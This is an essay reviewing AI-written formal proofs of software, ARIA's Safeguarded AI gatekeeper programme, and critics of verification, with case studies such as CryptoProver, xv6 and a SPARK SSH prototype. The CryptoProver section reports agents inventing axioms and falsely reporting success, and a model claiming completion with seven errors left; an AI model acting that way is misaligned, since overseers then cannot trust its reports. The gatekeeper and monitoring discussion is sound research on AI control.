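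The second step is right for a computer that we can describe completely. It doesn't need Gödel's work, because checking every state would be a proof. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to write, just as nobody can test 2¹²⁸ pairs of numbers. A system can be safe even if nobody can find the proof, and it can also have a flaw that no attacker will ever find. If we fail to find a proof, we still don't know whether the system is safe.

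Their other argument, which doesn't have this problem, is that a safe system is of little use to people who can't tell whether to trust it. A clever adversary can fake test results or manipulate people's beliefs, but it can't make a sound checker accept a false theorem. This is a good reason to prefer proofs where they are available. The argument is weaker for systems that act in the physical world, because confidence in a world model comes from measurements and experiments, which are the kind of evidence that, by this argument, we shouldn't trust.

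Tegmark and Omohundro base an ambitious plan on this claim. Software would carry a proof that it obeys the rules, and powerful computer chips would run only software with such a proof. Other secure hardware would check that a physical action is allowed before a machine carries it out. In their example, terrorists use AI to design and release a virus. The AI system that designs molecules, the chips it runs on, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. Most of the deployed software would be ordinary code, because they think neural networks are too messy to verify easily. A neural network would do the learning, and AI tools would then turn what it had learned into code.

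All of this would need worldwide hardware standards. They defend the expense by asking whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. They would begin with things that are easy to specify, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding efforts to build the tools for guaranteed safe AI since 2024. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. Its first director, Dalrymple, divided the work into three technical areas in his programme thesis. The first was a common language for world models, specifications and certificates, with a checker. The second was machine learning, to adapt leading AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that a verifier could approve. The third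 was applications, such as balancing electricity grids or managing supply chains.

One specification in the thesis limits the chance that an AI controller harms somebody to less than 1 in 10,000. It counts only people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing, so harm from a blackout that was going to happen anyway would not count against a grid controller.

Dalrymple also hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers until such systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. In his simplified model of their choice, an agreement could hold if the work took less than 15 years and brought in more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

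In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund. The programme would focus on a broader set of tools, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

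Nora Ammann later replaced him as director, and he became a technical adviser. In May 2026 Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, published the second version of the thesis. It moves the £18 million for machine learning into tools and reduces the three areas to two:

- Tooling covers the theory, the software infrastructure, ways for people to check AI-written specifications, and the question of who should decide which risks are acceptable.
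- Applications begins with cybersecurity, and may later extend to energy, transport and medical devices.

Ammann still wants certificates for systems that contain neural networks, along with monitors and backup controllers. The programme's purpose has changed more. She judges that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with more secure software. Rapid progress in AI has given the programme better provers than Dalrymple expected, but it has also left less time to reach the international agreement that his plan called for.

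Ammann is also cautious about how much an untrusted prover can contribute to the programme. She writes that the benefit from AI will still depend on how reliable and well aligned the models are, and she lists as an open question whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, past the programme's end in 2027.

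## The view that cheap proofs change little or come too late

Few critics of formal verification now dispute that AI can write long proofs. Some say that software was never unreliable because proofs took too much work, so making them easier to write will change little. Others agree that proofs would help, but expect attackers and AI developers to benefit from the same skill first.

In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) recalls that engineers long considered formal verification useful in a few niche cases at best. He attributes the shift toward a more favorable view to AI coding, partly because people no longer understand the programs that AI agents write for them.

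### Whether labour was ever the limit

Kleppmann's economic argument works best if a proof removes nearly all the risk of a damaging flaw. Sceptics think it removes much less. If p is the chance of damage without the proof and q is the chance that remains with it, the developer gains only when

cost of the proof < s × (p − q) × L

In the earlier example, with L at $10 million and s at one fifth, a proof that lowers the risk only from 5% to 4% is worth $20,000 to the developer, so they should refuse it even at a price of $40,000.

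The sceptics' general case needs three premises: most of the damaging failures lie outside what theorems cover, AI can't supply the missing requirements, and cheaper methods catch many of the flaws that a proof would rule out. Wayne made a similar argument in *Why don't people use formal methods* in 2019, before AI could write serious proofs. He thought that "it's too expensive" was partly true but explained little.

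### What Antithesis found

Antithesis, which sells software testing, spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the code, according to Inc. Russia. Its chief executive, Will Wilson, added that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. The article doesn't describe the theorems or the faults, so the proofs may have been sound and the faults may have been in something they didn't cover.

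Antithesis runs a customer's software inside a simulated computer, where repeating a run reproduces every event in the same order. The system tries many sequences of messages and failures, and engineers can replay any that cause problems. This tests the operating system and libraries, which a proof about the program usually assumes are correct. In Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), the host, Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street, said that the tool found bugs his engineers had missed with a similar simulator of their own. Jane Street is a customer of Antithesis and led a $105 million funding round for the company, according to Antithesis (2026).

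Wilson told Minsky that customers often freeze when he asks them what properties their system should have. They do better with narrow questions, such as whether the system should still answer when two of its three copies are running. Wilson also thinks testers can manage with incomplete requirements, because small faults tend to grow into crashes or obvious nonsense. Minsky objected that a trading system could place orders slightly larger than it should and never crash. Neither a test nor a proof will catch that fault until somebody states how large the orders should be.

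Hillel Wayne, who wrote the 2019 essay, joined Antithesis in 2026. In a post for Antithesis (2026), he explained why with a small C++ program. Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) each check whether a counter is zero and add one if it is. The counter should end at 1, but if both threads check before either adds one, it ends at 2. A proof about the real program would have to account for the rules of C++ threads, the compiler's optimisations and the number of processor cores. If the programmer later moved the counter to a separate database, they would have to start the proof again.

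Testing did badly here too. Wayne ran the program 100,000 times without a failure, then 6 million more times with 8 failures. At that rate, 100,000 runs would have only about a one-in-eight chance of revealing the bug. He also described the design in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as a series of steps, and used a tool to explore every possible order of the steps. The design passed when the model treated checking and adding as one step, and the tool found the bug only after he split them into two.

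Wayne concludes that formal methods are expensive but useful for small critical parts. Antithesis has proved one such part of its own software. Its *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes combining AI, TLA+ models and the company's own testing on two libraries that keep copies of data in agreement. Wilson doesn't oppose proofs either. He told Minsky that no single technique can find every bug, and cited Turing's halting problem, which shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. That result rules out a universal method, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct.

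Optimists can reply that some of the most valuable theorems need no special knowledge of the program. Memory safety, for example, means much the same thing for every C program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an online essay, attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, though the share varies between programs. If 70% of the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox were memory-safety bugs, a proof of memory safety would have ruled out about 296 and left defenders about 127 to find.

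### When AI writes the specification too

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI writes the specifications, Inc. Russia reports. Both worked on the seL4 proof, and few people have more experience with what a specification can miss. They run the verification company Proofcraft, so they are not arguing against verification itself.

The danger is easiest to see when one model writes everything. Suppose a developer asks for a function that withdraws money from an account, and the model writes both the code and this specification:

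new balance = old balance − amount

The proof succeeds, but nothing requires the amount to be positive, so a customer who withdraws −$100 gains $100. The code and the specification share this gap because they come from the same misunderstanding. If the code had a given error 5% of the time, and an independent author left the matching gap in the specification 5% of the time, both would occur in 0.25% of cases. If the same model always makes the two mistakes together, both occur in 5% of cases, and the proof catches none of these errors.

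Wayne's experience suggests that people with little training won't notice. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, he reports that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", and that beginners who use AI to write them get poor results. He had earlier found AI very helpful to experts, so the user's skill seems to matter a great deal.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the label "verified" may also come to mean less. Anyone can check a reported bug by running the example, but a proof makes a claim about every input, so an error in the definitions or the machine model can undermine all of it. Readers once relied on peer review and the researchers' reputations to rule out trivial theorems. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine.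 He remains optimistic about verification, but wants people to say which properties they have proved instead of calling a whole program verified.

Supporters reply that AI can also help people find the gaps. A tool could look for surprising behaviour that the specification allows, such as the withdrawal of −$100, and show it to the developer, who would decide whether it is acceptable. *How to solve secure program synthesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests tools of this kind. It treats the problem as mainly one of designing good interfaces for people, and finds no sign that the autoformalisation companies are working on it. If such tools work, Andronick and Klein's warning will apply mostly to developers who don't use them.

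### Hatfield-Dodds on proofs about AI

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, accepts that verification belongs in a portfolio of safety methods but objects to three larger hopes for it. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million developers use, and was speaking for himself, not his employer.

He began with proofs about the model itself. Even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Researchers can simplify the problem by treating the parameters as exact numbers, but computers round them, so the theorem would describe a different system from the one that runs. Dalrymple's gatekeeper avoids this objection by checking each action instead of proving anything about the neural network that proposed it.

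Hatfield-Dodds says of the gatekeeper that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and a better prover doesn't help with that. He would rather people spent the time listing the dangers and asking directly why each one would or wouldn't happen. Supporters can answer that a written model gives critics something specific to challenge, and that a monitor can raise an alarm when the world stops matching the model.

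His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences with a proof of safety. He thinks this would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of human genetic material does. Engineers might be able to prove a more modest theorem, that a machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. That would help against someone copying a known virus, but not against someone designing a new one.

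The third hope is that AI will build verified tools that people can use instead of a generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes such tools but expects people to keep using machine learning because it will outperform the tools at many tasks. He also thinks a tool can easily become an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries that action out. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this with hardware that runs only proved software, but that requires the worldwide standards they propose.

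He gave the talk in October 2024, before most of the progress in AI proofs. But only his point about the size of neural networks depends much on how good provers are, so his other objections are nearly as strong as they were then.

### Who benefits first

No well-known critic seems to have set out the full argument about timing, but parts of it appear in several places. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, another LessWrong post, employees of leading AI companies privately expect freely downloadable models to be hacking widely very soon. They also expect to learn how to make AI safe, but not fast enough. This is second-hand, though there are public signs of the same trend. Soni reported in October that researchers had used AI to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language for websites, which set off a global rush to patch them. Put together, the argument has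 four premises:

1. The same skill is useful for attack, AI research and proof. A model that can reason carefully about a program can look for its weak points as well as prove it correct. Supporters reply that developers can train models specifically to write proofs, and can give defenders access to a new model before its release.
2. Attackers and AI developers can use the skill at once. An intruder doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. An AI company can use a better coding model on its next project the same day, and measure whether the work goes faster. The hopeful reply is that the same gains help people build verification tools.
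3. Defenders need more steps. They have to write specifications, often redesign the software, and get users to install the result. Supporters point to Microsoft, which is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt in the form its engineers write it, with no redesign. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," its engineer Son Ho said, in slides from Lean (2026).
4. Serious harm happens during the delay. Buterin, as we saw, expects the danger to pass.

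The third premise follows Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one stage of a job can't save more time than that stage took. Wilson and Sverre, in *We won, what now?*, apply the law to programming, where AI now writes code quickly and checking it takes most of the time. The law also applies to verification. Suppose a team needs 6 months to write a specification, 18 months to prove the code and 12 months to get it to users. If AI makes the proof a hundred times faster, that stage takes about five days, but the whole project still takes about 18 months. The same speed-up would cut an attacker's three-month search for a flaw to about a day.

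But in this example AI also shortens the period of exposure, when the attacker is ready and the defence is not, from 33 months to about 18. The attacker gains because he can find more flaws in that time. So the argument depends on how much damage each month of exposure does, as well as on who finishes first.

Proof labour may not disappear for large programs either. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the effort grows with the square of a program's length:

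person-years = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)² ÷ AI speed-up

The figures of 20 person-years and 10,000 lines are seL4's, rounded. With a tenfold speed-up, verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years, or five years for 40 people working in parallel. The essay therefore recommends verifying small, widely used programs, along with other measures that produce results sooner.

The estimate relies on one project, and the essay's expected speed-up of 3 to 10 times now looks cautious. Its most recent mathematical example is the 2025 Olympiad. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook estimates that people would have needed about 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page proof, which took OpenAI 17 hours. His figure is rough because it assumes 800 hours of human work per page. What has to be proved is also clearer in mathematics than in most software.

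One worry is that AI research will move so fast that safety proofs always apply to last year's system. A gatekeeper addresses this well, because a company can replace the AI system behind it without redoing the proof. But a more capable system may find actions whose effects the world model leaves out. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't account for those effects, so the people relying on it would have to improve the world model before the new system found such actions.

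### What measurement could settle

Several of these disagreements are about quantities that researchers could measure. They could count the flaws that turn up in verified programs and record whether the theorem covered each one, which would give an estimate of q. To test AI-written specifications, they could plant errors in correct programs and see how many the specifications catch. They could also time each stage of a verification project and compare the total with how long attackers take to exploit a newly discovered flaw.

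Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the figures. Wilson's customers choose between more safety and faster development. He thinks makers of pacemakers should choose safety, but a company that makes a simple game may reasonably choose speed.

The stakes are much higher for advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro value human survival at up to $50 trillion, and at that figure a proof that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $50 million. Hatfield-Dodds could accept this arithmetic and still think the same money would buy more safety if spent on threat modelling. Nobody can run an experiment to show which side is right, so the choice depends on how much people will pay for a guarantee whose assumptions they can't fully check.

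## How far proof skill has carried over from mathematics to real software

The case for cheap verification depends on AI's skill at proving theorems carrying over to ordinary programs. In 2026, several teams tested this on software that people use or teach with. Their AI agents, language models that run commands and act on the results with little supervision, finished proofs that would once have taken specialists months or years. In every project, though, people still wrote or checked the statements to be proved, and the most striking figures leave out that work.

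### A cryptographic library in 11.4 hours

Signal uses curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, had AI agents prove it correct with the automatic verifier Verus. Their system, CryptoProver, took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in model fees. The developers of the original proof had reported that it took three people five months of focused work.

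The numbers in this arithmetic are too big for one machine word, so the library stores each of them in several pieces. A typical statement to prove about addition is

value(add(a, b)) = (value(a) + value(b)) mod p

where value(a) is the number that the stored pieces represent and p is the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Many statements of this kind stand between the code and the library's public functions.

People supplied the contracts for the public functions, which state what each one must return. They also supplied a trusted library of definitions and arithmetic facts, including 48 axioms, and the order in which to prove the modules. The agents wrote everything in between, both the specifications of the internal helper functions and the proofs. An agent gains nothing by making an internal specification too weak, because Verus then can't establish the public contract from it. The work on each module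 goes like this:

1. A fresh agent session receives the module and its unproved statements.
2. The agent edits the internal specifications and proofs.
3. A control program runs Verus and a set of automatic checks. Among other things, these reject any change to the fixed contracts, any new axiom and any edit that breaks another module.
4. If everything passes, the module is finished. Otherwise the agent receives the errors and tries again, up to a limit on time and attempts.

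Sun and colleagues added several of these checks after agents in an earlier version invented axioms and reported success. They also gave the same model the same task without the control program, the checks or the search tools. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117.17 and reported that it had finished, with seven errors still in the code. That was a single run, but it suggests that the system around the model contributed a lot to the success. With CryptoProver, another Claude model also completed the proof, in 62.3 hours for $856.55.

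Fifteen person-months at $200,000 a person-year would cost $250,000, more than 500 times CryptoProver's cost. Sun and colleagues rightly warn against this kind of comparison. The five months are calendar time, and the 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent preparing the contracts, the trusted library and the proof order. The team had also tuned the system on the same library, and one earlier campaign on that library cost $1,452. They expect a large saving in human effort but did not measure it.

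Their smaller test, on a library nobody had verified before, divided the work the same way. People first wrote and checked a formal version of the published standard for the ChaCha20 encryption method. CryptoProver then took 15 minutes, at a cost of $4.14, to prove that a Rust implementation meets that formal version. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

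### An operating system, instruction by instruction

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved theorems about a whole operating-system kernel, xv6. It is a small Unix-like system that Kaashoek helped write for teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and it wasn't designed for verification. The theorems are about the compiled kernel's 8,725 machine instructions running on a detailed model of a RISC-V processor (RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions), so a compiler bug can't undermine the result.

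Eight processor cores run the kernel at once, and any of them could change memory that another is using. Kaashoek and Zeldovich handle this with concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof owns certain pieces of memory or hardware, and code may touch only what its proof owns. A core gains ownership of shared data by taking its lock, and must leave the data in an agreed condition before releasing the lock. This makes it possible to prove functions correct one at a time.

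The ownership rule exposed a bug in how xv6 writes to its console. Kernel messages and the output of ordinary programs took two different paths, and agents could prove each path correct separately. But both proofs required ownership of the same output queue, so they couldn't be combined. The bug was that the two paths could overflow the queue if they ran at the same time.

The main theorem is about what a user sees on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program. This holds whatever order the cores act in, and after power cuts.

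The project took 102 days. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts to Claude, with a median length of 13 words. The true number of prompts is higher because about 9% of the session records are missing. The agents ran for a combined 2,153 hours. The team paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud machines. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the text-search program grep, as well as one bug in the standard RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean.

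That comes to about nine prompts for every ten lines of kernel code, whereas seL4 took half a working day per line. Two people working all 102 days would have put in 204 person-days, a little under one person-year. Starting from seL4's figures, the rule of thumb that effort grows with the square of a program's length gives about 9 person-years for a program of xv6's size. On that estimate, AI made the work roughly ten times faster, and the proof also covers several things that seL4's leaves out, such as multiple cores and a disk controller that writes directly to memory.

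The researchers' skill mattered a great deal. They found the agents good at proving a function correct when it had a clear specification, but "not at all good at" inventing abstractions. When agents began on the file system, they described every operation in terms of the raw bytes on the disk, and their specifications grew until the agents could make no more progress. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them reason about files and directories instead, and the agents then finished the proofs. In three other cases, the researchers had to discard an approach and start again until the third version worked. A team that knew less about operating systems might not have recognised the problem.

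### Why the xv6 proof is so long

The xv6 development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of kernel code. For seL4 the ratio was 23. This doesn't mean that xv6 was ten times harder to verify, because the two counts include different things:

- Software tools generated about 331,000 of the xv6 lines from the processor model, the compiled programs and test results. Without them the ratio is 190.
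- The total also covers general facts about the processor and proofs about seven user programs. The part about the kernel itself comes to 109 lines of proof per line of code.
- The agents spelled out many steps that a human would leave to an automatic search, because the longer proofs are faster to check.

After finishing, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate the development into Lean, which roughly halved its length. So the ratio can differ by a factor of two for the same theorem and program. The amount people must read is a better measure of the work left for them. For the console theorem, that is 4,627 lines of definitions by the two researchers and 21,212 lines of the RISC-V model.

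### Security software in Ada

In both of those projects, people had already written the code. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026), who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write the programs too. The collection of programs includes encryption methods, network protocols and a messaging client. They are written in SPARK, a subset of Ada built for verification, and GNATprove checks them automatically. Philipp gave direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for the agents' modules.

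GNATprove confirmed 49,280 proof obligations across 77,700 lines. An obligation can be as small as showing that one array index stays in range, so the total is a poor measure of correctness. For most modules, including every network protocol and every encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, the proofs establish only that the program never overflows, reads outside an array or uses uninitialised data. Such a program can still give wrong answers, and Philipp's tests found some that did. The proofs of full correctness cover the hash functions, the AES cipher, one elliptic-curve function and a hash map. A person wrote the hash map, which accounts for 5,039 of the obligations.

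Philipp estimates that agents made supervision 20 to 40 times cheaper than verification by hand. The upper figure comes from one encryption method, FrodoKEM. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof, while Philipp spent six hours supervising the agent:

240 ÷ 6 = 40

Counting review and the time spent preparing the agent's instructions brings it down to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. It also concerns a proof that the program has no run-time errors, so it doesn't show what the saving would be for a proof of full correctness. FrodoKEM, a prototype of the SSH remote-login protocol and a second encryption method together took only 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees.

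### Signal's protocol on an Arm processor

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, which it had used on libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption protocol. The libsignal theorems, like those for xv6, are about compiled code, in this case for Arm processors. People and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). One goal is to keep messages protected before and after an attacker briefly gains control of a device.

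Agents running Gemini 4 Carbon then wrote the proofs in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million showing that the machine instructions carry it out. The agents marked 1% of the codebase for people to review, which would be about 65,000 lines if it means 1% of the Lean code. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that readers have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. That is almost exactly the total for xv6's console theorem, although Signal's proof is four times as long.

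The whole effort took four weeks. As a test, the researchers reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. This is evidence that the specifications are not trivial, since a theorem too weak to matter would probably have held for the faulty versions too.

According to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), the DeepMind team had a head start from earlier proofs about smaller parts of Signal's code, and Google declined to disclose the cost. This makes it hard to estimate how much the result would cost to reproduce from scratch. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said the method was still a long way from covering all the world's software.

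DeepMind's proof assumes that the low-level cryptography is correct, Libnanews reports. CryptoProver's result probably covers some of that layer, since Signal uses the same curve library. But CryptoProver's proof is written in Verus and covers Rust source code, while DeepMind's is written in Lean and covers Arm instructions. Somebody would have to prove that the two descriptions of the curve arithmetic agree before the results could support each other. Galois's warning about proofs that don't combine applies even here, where two strong teams worked on the same application within months of each other.

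### The projects side by side

| Project | Code covered | Property proved | Size of proof | Human effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoProver on curve25519-dalek | Main modules of a Rust library | Public functions meet their contracts | 196 proof functions, with about half as many lines as the human proof | Contracts, trusted library and proof order; hours not measured | $466.99 |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, as compiled | Kernel safety and permitted console output | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | Two people, 102 days, at least 6,058 prompts | Under $3,000, plus cloud machines |
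| Ada/SPARK collection | 77,700 lines | No run-time errors; full correctness for some parts | 49,280 obligations | 16 hours for three modules | €150 for the same three |
| AlphaProof Code | Signal's protocol library, as compiled | Confidentiality and authentication | 6.5 million lines of Lean | Four weeks, with expert review of specifications | Undisclosed |
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | Code meets its specification | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 20 person-years | About $4 million at $200,000 a person-year |

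None of these savings comes from a trial in which similar teams did the same work with and without AI. A much lower estimate comes from the slides from Lean, which describe a proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move, the part of its compiler that stops programs from misusing references to data. The proof took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, a four- to fivefold saving. The evidence supports a large reduction in proof labour, but anyone planning a project could reasonably expect a saving anywhere from fourfold to fortyfold.

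### Why mathematics has moved faster

The basic method is the same in mathematics and software. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a system that proved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, for a few hundred dollars a problem. Its simplest version was a language model that wrote Lean, read the error messages and tried again. That version proved all nine Erdős problems too, though it cost more on the hardest ones. CryptoProver and the xv6 agents use much the same method with a different checker.

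A mathematician can publish proofs for nine of 353 problems and ignore the rest, but someone verifying a program has to prove every statement. When Sun and colleagues removed the existing proofs from curve25519-dalek, 1,178 statements were left to prove. An agent that proved 99% of them would leave about 12, and any of those could hide a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The share of benchmark problems that a model solves is therefore a poor guide to whether it can verify a whole program. Philipp cites an earlier tool for Ada, Marmaragan, that closed every gap in 50.7% of its benchmark. His own agents completed every module he tried, although he selected the modules himself.

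Mathematics also offers more statements suitable for reinforcement learning than software does, because textbooks and contests are full of short problems and Mathlib already defines most of the terms. A useful statement about software often has to define the system and its environment first, as the console theorem does for xv6. Someone also has to check that each statement isn't too weak.

Official standards are of limited help. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that shipped cryptographic code rarely looks like the clean algorithm in the standard. It contains bit manipulations, special processor instructions and loops optimized for speed. A model trained only on clean algorithms would have little exposure to such code.

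Feedback is also slower. Checking the whole xv6 development takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept most checks shorter by giving each kernel function its own files, which also let agents work on separate functions at the same time. But when a proof failed because a shared specification was too weak, each revision took about an hour. That is slow for training, which needs a very large number of attempts.

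Anthropic's agents, working on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote nearly a hundred times as many lines a day as the xv6 agents did. Anthropic ran dozens of agents, while the xv6 project ran at most eight sessions at a time, so computing power explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from how much was known at the start. Mathematicians had understood the proof of Fermat's theorem for decades, and the agents had to translate it. Nobody had written down the conditions that keep xv6 safe, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to discover them by watching proofs fail.

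This may matter less as general models improve. *signal shot pre launch*, a set of slides on de Moura's website, describes how an AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. It then proved that, for any input smaller than a gigabyte and at every compression level,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The slides conclude that the barrier is now the tools around AI, not AI capability. That fits the evidence for code with such a short specification. Even here, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the files get smaller, because a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The library's ordinary tests have to check the compression.

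### What the projects leave out

Size is the most obvious gap. Anthropic's AI-written C compiler has 100,000 lines, 15 times as many as the xv6 kernel. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, its proof would be 24 million lines long, and a full check would take about 20 hours on the same machine if checking time grew in proportion. The Ada collection is closer in length, but it consists of many separate programs, and most of its proofs concern run-time errors. Teams have proved selected parts of large existing libraries. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents completed 22 proofs about parts of the decoder in liblzma, a widely used compression library, while people kept control of the contracts.

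The xv6 theorem also doesn't cover liveness, the requirement that something useful eventually happens. It restricts what the system may print but never requires it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it produces output, but that check can't rule out a rare deadlock after a month of use.

For smaller programs, AI-assisted proofs have begun to cover running time. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker designed to run inside the Linux kernel and help decide whether small programs from users are safe to load. Its developers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to write Lean proofs that the checker's time and memory use grow at most linearly. A program with such a bound must finish if it runs alone. Progress is harder to prove for a kernel, because whether one process advances depends on the scheduler, the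 locks and every other process.

Information leaks are another gap. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved that one xv6 process can't learn another's data. The method can handle secrecy, since both worked on a 2018 proof of confidentiality for a file system. AlphaProof Code covers the secrecy of messages, but the properties that Libnanews lists don't cover how long the code takes to run.

CryptoProver's claims do not cover the timing leaks that de Moura warns about or the other ways that hardware can give secrets away. Philipp checked several of his encryption programs for timing leaks with two testing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and required the agents' work to pass these tests before he accepted it. He found no leaks, but the tools can miss a leak that the tests don't trigger, and he leaves a machine-checked proof of constant running time to future work.

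## Wrong specifications and false assumptions in proved software

Every finished project in the previous section ended with a proof that a machine accepted. Such a proof establishes a conditional statement:

if A, then S

A proof that software meets its specification relies on a trusted base, which includes the proof checker, the hardware model and often a compiler. But users care whether the software does what they need, which is slightly different from meeting its specification. The proof guarantees that the software does what they need only if the trusted base is correct and any software that meets the specification also meets those needs.

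So a program with a machine-accepted proof can still fail because the specification omits or misstates part of W, or because something in A is false. These two faults need different remedies, since a second proof checker won't reveal a missing requirement and a close reading of the specification won't reveal a processor bug.

### Two fields in the wrong order

Philipp's Ada/SPARK collection includes a prototype of SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. When two computers open an SSH session, they agree on a shared secret K and compute a hash H of the exchange. Each then derives several keys by hashing these values together with a letter X that identifies the key. The standard and the agent's program did this differently:

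- standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
- agent: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The symbol ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Any change to a hash function's input gives an unrelated output, so the agent's keys were useless.

All 1,190 proof obligations for the SSH code passed despite the mistake, because they covered only run-time errors. The opening handshake also worked, since it uses H but none of the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed. Philipp warns that an agent's code and tests can share a wrong assumption, so that the tests pass anyway. Adding the key-derivation formula to the specification would have exposed the mistake only if whoever wrote it had copied the order of its inputs correctly.

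His FrodoKEM program had a similar fault. FrodoKEM stores the bits of a message in numbers called coefficients. The agent's encoder always put two bits in each, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The program still passed every obligation and the official test vectors (sample inputs with known answers) for that version. Only the vectors for the larger versions exposed the error.

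### A condition that excluded the bug

A specification can also go wrong through a condition that looks harmless. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, produces cryptographic evidence that a computer ran a program correctly. In October 2025, Succinct Labs and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified the system's core in Lean against the official RISC-V model, covering 62 instructions. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that one of the 62 was wrong.

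The instruction, JALR, makes a program jump to a new address. The processor should add an offset to a stored number and then set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out the second step and required the sum to be a multiple of 4. If the stored number is 1,000 and the offset is 5, the sum is 1,005, and a correct processor jumps to 1,004. SP1 rejected such a jump because 1,005 is not a multiple of 4.

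The theorem about JALR was true, but it assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, and the bug doesn't affect those inputs. Removing the assumption wouldn't have been enough, because the theorem shows only that every step SP1 accepts is correct. The bug made SP1 reject a correct step, and ruling that out requires the converse theorem, that SP1 accepts every correct step. The announcement had used the word "correctness" for the one-directional result.

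Standard RISC-V tests exposed the bug. SP1 passed 62 of 64, failing one because of the bug and the other because Succinct had never implemented the instruction being tested. Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small, since compilers almost never produce such jumps.

He also lists the four axioms that the proofs assume. Two of them state that a memory-protection check always succeeds, which the developers assumed because the check contains a loop too long for Lean to evaluate. A tool that lists axioms would show all four, but somebody has to read the theorem to find the JALR condition it contains.

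### The campaign that reported 97.1%

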